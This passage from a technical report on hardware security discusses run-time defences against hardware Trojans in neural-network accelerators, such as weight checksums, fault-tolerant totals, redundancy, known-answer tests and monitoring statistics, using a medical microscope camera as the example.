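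A fair test could copy the setup used by Puschner and colleagues. One team would put a dormant Trojan in some accelerators from a batch. Another team, without knowing which ones, would measure and image the whole batch and report its misses and false alarms. No published study appears to have done this with a Trojan that corrupts sensitive weights.

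## Protecting weights and checking them in operation

An accelerator can pass every test and inspection and still contain a dormant Trojan, so the owner also needs checks that run while the device is in use. A check can detect a wrong weight only if it reads the weight after the point where the Trojan changes it, so a hash of the stored network misses a Trojan that changes weights inside the chip.

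Lee and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can reach only the memory and bus outside the chip, the structures inside it, or the design itself. Encrypting and hashing the external memory helps against attackers outside the chip, but the owner needs checks inside the chip or on its outputs to protect against a Trojan.

### One altered weight and the checks it passes

The accelerator multiplies the weight of −37 from the earlier example by a pixel value of 100. If a Trojan flips the weight's sign on the short path between the register and the multiplier, the product is 3,700 instead of −3,700, and the neuron's total rises by 7,400.

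The copies in the external memory, the on-chip buffer and the register are still −37, so any check on those copies passes. The number is first wrong when it enters the multiplier, so only a check on the product, the total or some later result can reveal the error.

The table shows which checks would detect a change made at each point on the weight's route.

| Check | External memory | On-chip buffer | Register | Path to the multiplier |
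|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the stored network | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checksum on weights leaving the buffer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Checksum on the registers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second processing element fed from the same buffer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checksum on the layer's totals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Images with known scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A second processing element does not detect weights changed in the memory or the buffer, because both elements receive the same wrong weight and compute the same wrong product. It works well with a checksum on weights leaving the buffer, which detects these changes, while the second element detects errors that the checksum misses.

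Every "Yes" holds only if the Trojan is active during the check and affects the numbers being checked, and if the attacker hasn't disabled the check, which a dishonest design house could easily do. *BARE-AI*, which proposes a monitor inside the accelerator, concedes that a Trojan added during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the same chip. At least one check should therefore run on separate hardware.

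### Checksums on the way to the multiplier

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, designed a checker that reads weights as they travel from the on-chip weight memory to an 8 by 8 array of processing elements. It handles 16 weights at a time. The owner calculates 14 check bits in advance from the top seven bits of each weight, 112 bits in total. These check bits replace the lowest bit in 14 of the 16 weights, so the network takes up no extra memory and no weight changes by more than one step.

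As the weights pass through the checker, it tests whether they still match their check bits. The check bits are scrambled with a secret number stored in the chip's fuses, so it is hard for an attacker without that number to calculate new ones for an altered weight.

The checker detects every single-bit flip, including flips of the top bit. It adds 0.41% to the accelerator's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, and the accelerator never has to wait for it. With the checker, the slowest path through the circuit grew from 30.38 to 31.14 nanoseconds, which would lower the top clock speed by about 2%.

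Flipping a weight's sign or setting it to zero usually changes several bits of an 8-bit integer. For example, turning −37 (11011011) into 37 (00100101) inverts seven bits. The code is guaranteed to detect only up to four changed bits per block. Of all possible larger changes, about 1 in 16,000 would produce matching check bits by chance and go undetected. The checker would almost certainly flag a sign flip, but the 100% detection rate applies to single-bit flips.

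Rahaman and colleagues also tested a different checker that calculates a weighted sum of each block. It is slightly larger, at 0.51% of the area, and detects every flip of the second-highest bit but no flips of the top bit. Flipping the top bit changes the sum by a multiple of the interval at which the check repeats, so the check still passes. An assessor should ask for detection rates by bit position, since an average could hide a failure to detect flips of the most damaging bit.

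*SANAI* defends against faults in memory, so its checker sits right after the memory and would miss a Trojan in the registers. Moving the check next to the multipliers would cover the registers, but each of the 64 processing elements would then need its own checker, instead of sharing one on the common route. If each copy were as large as the original, the 64 copies would add about 26% to the area. A designer could instead use one checker that reads a different register in each clock cycle, but detection would be slower.

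### Checksums on the totals

A designer can check a layer's weighted sums after the multiplication by adding an extra neuron whose weights are the sums of the other neurons' corresponding weights. The extra neuron's weighted sum must equal the total of the others' weighted sums.

Suppose two neurons have the same inputs, 100 and 50. One has weights of −37 and 10, and the other has weights of 20 and 5. The extra neuron's weights are then −17 and 15.

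| | Correct weights | −37 changed to 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the first neuron | −3,200 | 4,200 |
| Total of the second neuron | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Sum of the two totals | −950 | 6,450 |
| Total of the extra neuron | −950 | −950 |

The mismatch appears no matter where along its route the weight was changed. Engineers call this approach algorithm-based fault tolerance. In a network the size of the digit classifier, one extra neuron per layer adds 1,296 multiplications to the original 268,800, or about 0.5%. The extra weights need more than 8 bits because each is the sum of up to 256 other weights.

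The comparison has to happen before ReLU, because the rule doesn't hold for ReLU's outputs. The check also doesn't cover anything that happens later, such as the change to the class scores in *FINN-Tro*.

### Correct weights with wrong connections

Some Trojans produce wrong totals from correct weights. The attack in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections* targets the switches that connect processing elements. A reconfigurable accelerator sets these switches differently for 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 11 by 11 grids of weights. When the Trojan inverts one control bit, the accelerator can add the result from one group of elements to another group's total, or leave some products out of a total.

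In tests with LeNet, AlexNet and VGG on an FPGA-based accelerator, this Trojan lowered accuracy by between 8.93% and 86.20% while adding 0.27% to the hardware. The largest losses came from a version that was active whenever the accelerator used a particular grid size, and the smaller ones from a version that responds to a 20-bit pattern in the image data. Only 0.45% of ordinary MNIST images contained the pattern, too few to explain even the smaller losses, so the test images presumably included some altered to contain it.

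Every checksum on the weights would pass during this attack. The checksum on the totals could also pass if the same misconnected elements calculate the extra neuron's total, because the error would then affect both sides of the comparison equally. To prevent this, the designer would have to calculate the extra total in a separate circuit.

The paper's own defence is a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences and so varies from chip to chip. A signal travels along two nearly identical paths with 64 switching stages, and the output is 0 or 1 depending on which path is faster. The accelerator's control bits determine the route through the stages. If a Trojan changes a control bit, the signal takes a different route, and some outputs no longer match those the owner recorded earlier.

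Each output has only two possible values and would often match by chance, so the owner has to compare many outputs. To locate the Trojan, the owner bypasses four stages at a time. If the mismatch disappears when a set of four is bypassed, the altered bit belongs to that set. The paper reports that the circuit detected and located the Trojans on the FPGA.

For this defence, the owner needs recordings from the same chip, made while its control bits were correct. The Trojan must also be active during the check, since a dormant one doesn't change the bits. The defence doesn't examine the weights, so it can supplement a weight checksum but not replace it.

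### Repeating part of the calculation

If three copies of a processing element feed a circuit that takes the majority result, one corrupted copy does not change the result. Tripling a whole accelerator takes a lot of extra hardware, so Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025), in *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, looked for the elements where protection matters most.

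They built accelerators for three lightweight networks and trained them on greyscale photographs of traffic signs. Their attacker works at the integration or manufacturing stage and can alter one processing element. They attacked each type of layer in turn and measured the share of images that the classifier got wrong. These are the results for the full set of 43 signs:

| Part attacked | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | GhostNet |
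|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Convolution | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Fully connected layer | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Max pooling, centre of the image | 16% | 24% | 25% |
| ReLU6, centre of the image | 73% | 88% | 91% |
| Final choice of class | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Max pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values.) The layers look so different partly because each kind has a different Trojan. In the final layer, the Trojan picks the lowest class score instead of the highest, which is bound to be wrong. In ReLU6, it allows values outside the permitted range of 0 to 6. In the convolution and fully connected layers, it only switches a multiplier to a less precise mode.

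The results therefore don't show that convolution is safe from a Trojan that zeroes a weight or flips its sign. Sun and colleagues leave the convolution elements unprotected, even though a Trojan that targets sensitive weights would most likely act there. An assessor who used the same procedure with a more damaging Trojan might get a very different list.

The first defence, selective hardware redundancy, triples the vulnerable elements and takes a majority vote. It corrects errors immediately and increases the area by 6% to 10%, compared with 99% for protecting every element.

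A version that takes up less chip area, selective hardware and time redundancy, adds two checking elements and a spare for each type of element. In every clock cycle, the checking elements repeat the work of one ordinary element. The majority of the three results decides whether that element is faulty, and if it is, the spare takes over. This adds only 0.2% to 0.4% to the area, but a full round of checks takes 52 to 148 clock cycles, depending on the network. At 100 MHz, 148 cycles last about 1.5 microseconds, so the defence finds a persistent fault almost at once. A payload that acts for a single cycle would usually escape, because each element is checked only once per round and ShuffleNetV2, for example, has 144 ReLU6 elements.

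Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence and chooses an unprotected element. Networks with the tripled elements then misclassified 9% to 14% of images, and those with the lower-overhead version misclassified 5% to 14%, compared with 4% to 9% for clean networks. These figures cover only the Trojans in the study, and some come from a test set of 180 images, where an error rate of 9% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way.

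Majority voting fails if the attacker alters the voting circuit or two of the three copies. Sun and colleagues suggest adding more copies if the attacker can alter more elements. Extra copies don't help if the Trojan is in the design they were all made from, because they then all agree on the wrong result. The study excludes attackers at the design stage, but the microscope camera's design house would be such an attacker.

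### Known answers and a second platform

The camera company can check the finished scores without relying on the chip's designers by inserting an image with known scores among the patients' images, as in the tests before deployment. If a camera classifies 30 images a second, one check a minute uses 1 in 1,800 images and would reveal a persistent Trojan within about a minute. If the payload affects every fifth image at unpredictable times relative to the checks, ten checks have an 89% chance of revealing it.

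Testing with known images won't expose a Trojan whose trigger depends on something those images lack. To detect one, the company needs to recheck real images on a second platform, such as an ordinary processor running the same quantised network. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier method, FM-ModComp, that compares hardware and software results and modifies intermediate values to make a trigger more likely to fire.

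The second platform is usually slower, so it can recheck only a sample. If it rechecks 1 in 100 images at random, the Trojan must corrupt 299 images before the platform has a 95% chance of rechecking at least one of them. At the trigger rate that Frman and colleagues claim for SBWS, and if each firing affects one image, the camera would take about 35 working days to produce that many. If a Trojan corrupted every image, the rechecks would detect it within seconds.

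### Monitoring the outputs of each layer

*BARE-AI* uses counters in the accelerator to measure statistics of each layer's output, such as its average, spread and share of zeros. A small classifier compares these with figures from the clean network to detect whether something has changed.

The monitor detected bit flips more reliably when there were more of them or when they were more damaging. With one random flip, it was right 91.3% of the time and had a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. With eight, it was right 97.4% of the time and had a false-alarm rate of 2.9%. In floating-point networks, it was right 95% to 98% of the time for exponent bits, 90% to 93% for sign bits and 70% to 75% for fraction bits. The lower accuracy for fraction bits suggests that the monitor would struggle to detect the early stages of a gradual attack, when each weight has moved only slightly.

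Two details make the results hard to apply to a product. The detection rates come from a combination of three large classifiers running in software, whereas the area and energy figures are for a much smaller network that would run on the chip. The false-alarm rate would also be unworkable if it applied to single images, since a camera classifying 30 images a second would raise more than one false alarm a second. The company could wait for several alarms in a row, but false alarms caused by the same unusual slide would probably also be consecutive.

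The table compares the run-time methods as published. None of the detection figures is for a Trojan that corrupts sensitive weights.

| Method | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight checksum (Rahaman and colleagues) | Every single-bit flip before the array | No rate given for the hardware | 0.41% area, 0.63% dynamic power |
| Layer statistics (*BARE-AI*) | 91.3% correct for one flip, 97.4% for eight | 2.9% to 4.2% | Under 4% area, under 3% energy, about 10% more time |
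| Tripled elements (Sun and colleagues) | Corrects one bad copy at once | No rate given | 6% to 10% area |
| Elements checked in turn (Sun and colleagues) | Persistent faults within 52 to 148 cycles | No rate given | 0.2% to 0.4% area |

### Which weights to guard first

When a check takes memory or time for each weight it covers, the designer can limit it to the sensitive weights. The abstract of *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* describes the paper's sensitivity analysis as a basis for protecting accelerators as well as a way to choose attack targets.

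Alongside the hardware checker, Rahaman and colleagues developed software that corrects errors in the stored weights, and they measured how much of a network it has to cover. They corrupted 2% of the bits in one layer at a time, ranked the layers by how much accuracy fell, and protected the most sensitive layers first. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the most sensitive 1% of weights were in layers that held 24.8% of the network. Protecting those layers kept accuracy at 95.0% even when 6% of the bits were wrong. Also covering the next 8% of weights doubled the amount of protection but did not improve accuracy.

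The ranking also worked against deliberately chosen bit flips. When progressive bit search made 500 flips in several networks, 76% to 100% of them were in protected weights. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.1% without protection but stayed at 94.9% with 10% of the weights protected.

On ImageNet, however, the same protection left ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 1.5%. The software corrected every error in the protected weights, but the flips in the other 90% still ruined the network. The protection also depends on how the weights are ranked. In tests on language models, a ranking by size left out the small layers that the attack targeted, so the protected model collapsed as if it had no protection. A ranking that included gradients selected those layers.

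A designer can estimate this remaining risk before building anything. After choosing which weights to protect, the designer repeats the search with those weights excluded and measures how much accuracy falls after, say, ten changes to the rest. If it falls too far, more weights need protection. Combining a low-overhead check on all the weights with stronger protection for the sensitive ones would leave fewer weights exposed than protecting only a short list.

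### The number of images needed to notice a small loss

The company may also notice a Trojan because the camera becomes less accurate. To measure this in use, a pathologist has to label some of the images. If the normal accuracy is $p$ and the company wants to notice a drop of $d$, the number of labelled images it needs is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{8.57\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

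The value 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and 1.282 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real drop. At a normal accuracy of 92%, detecting a one-point drop requires (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.92 × 0.08 / 0.01², or about 6,300 images. Detecting a drop half as large requires four times as many.

| Drop in accuracy | Labelled images | Time at 100 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 3 days |
| 2 points | 1,600 | 16 days |
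| 1 point | 6,300 | 9 weeks |
| 0.5 points | 25,200 | 8 months |
| 0.1 points | 631,000 | 17 years |

The formula assumes that the company knows the normal accuracy precisely. If the company estimates that accuracy from another sample of the same size, each sample needs twice as many images. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely: if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, twelve monthly tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

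If a Trojan lowers accuracy gradually, the loss grows while the company collects labels. Suppose accuracy falls by 0.05 points a day and the pathologist labels 100 images a day. After $T$ days, the average loss over the whole period is 0.025$T$ points and the sample contains 100$T$ images. Putting these into the formula gives

$$100\,T = \frac{8.57 \times 0.92 \times 0.08}{(0.00025\,T)^2}$$

and $T$ is about 47 days. By then, the camera has lost 2.3 points. IEEE calls this kind of attack exceptionally difficult to detect, and for accuracy measurements that is fair.

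The company should compare each month's accuracy with the accuracy at delivery, not with the previous month's. A loss of 0.3 points a month would look like chance variation, but it would add up to 3.6 points in a year.

The company needs far fewer images if it reuses a fixed set and compares each answer with the one it recorded at delivery. An accelerator that uses integer arithmetic should never change an answer, so a single difference is enough to reveal a fault. A one-point drop in accuracy changes at least 1% of the answers, so 230 images have a 90% chance of including one that changed. For a drop of 0.1 points, about 2,300 images are enough, compared with 631,000 newly labelled ones. Labelled images from patients remain useful because they can reveal Trojans whose triggers never fire on the fixed set.

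Regularly reloading the weights from a clean file can limit gradual damage. If the Trojan changes a stored copy a little at a time, each reload restores the correct value. The increase in loss is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so reloading ten times as often cuts the largest increase to about a hundredth. Reloading does nothing against a Trojan that keeps its own record of the accumulated change.

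### What to do after an alarm

Most alarms will probably have an innocent cause, such as a memory fault, an ageing chip or a mistake in an update. The camera company can work through the possibilities in this order:

1. Withhold the camera's answer and send the image to a pathologist or a second platform. If an alarm simply stopped all work, an attacker could disable the camera by causing alarms.
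2. Leave the power on and save the image, the scores, the results of every check and the time since the last reset. A restart could erase the evidence.
3. Run the same image and some known images again, on this camera and on the reference platform. If both agree but patients' images are still getting worse results, the cause is more likely a new stain or lamp.
4. Check the stored file, reload the weights and repeat the test for at least as long as the camera had been running before the alarm. An error that returns with a clean file points to the circuit. A short test proves little, because a Trojan may have gone dormant again.
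5. Test other cameras with the same chip and configuration. Ageing and radiation rarely affect the same weight in several devices, so a repeated error suggests a design fault or a Trojan.

Automatic repair is risky if the cause is unknown. *BARE-AI* identifies the layers whose outputs have shifted most and resets any weight in them that is unusually far from its layer's average. A zeroed weight is normally close to the average, so this repair would leave it at zero. The method also cannot distinguish a large weight from its negative, since both are about equally far from an average near zero.

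The reported results are also inconsistent. *BARE-AI* describes a repair that, after 100 sign flips, raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 29.3% to 46.9%, but a table lists 94.1% after repair for a network whose accuracy the attack had also lowered to 29.3%. That would be higher than the clean accuracy of 93.1%.

Correcting the stored weights, as Rahaman and colleagues do, repairs a memory fault, but a Trojan can corrupt them again. A repair has to avoid the altered circuit, for example by switching to a spare element that the attacker didn't touch. On an FPGA, the company can use separate tools to build a new configuration from a trusted description. With an ASIC, it would have to replace the chip or move the work to another processor. As a stopgap, the company could reorder the neurons within each layer, which moves the weights to different places without changing the network's outputs. A Trojan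 tied to one register would then corrupt a different weight, probably a less sensitive one, but a Trojan that selects weights by their values might still find its targets.
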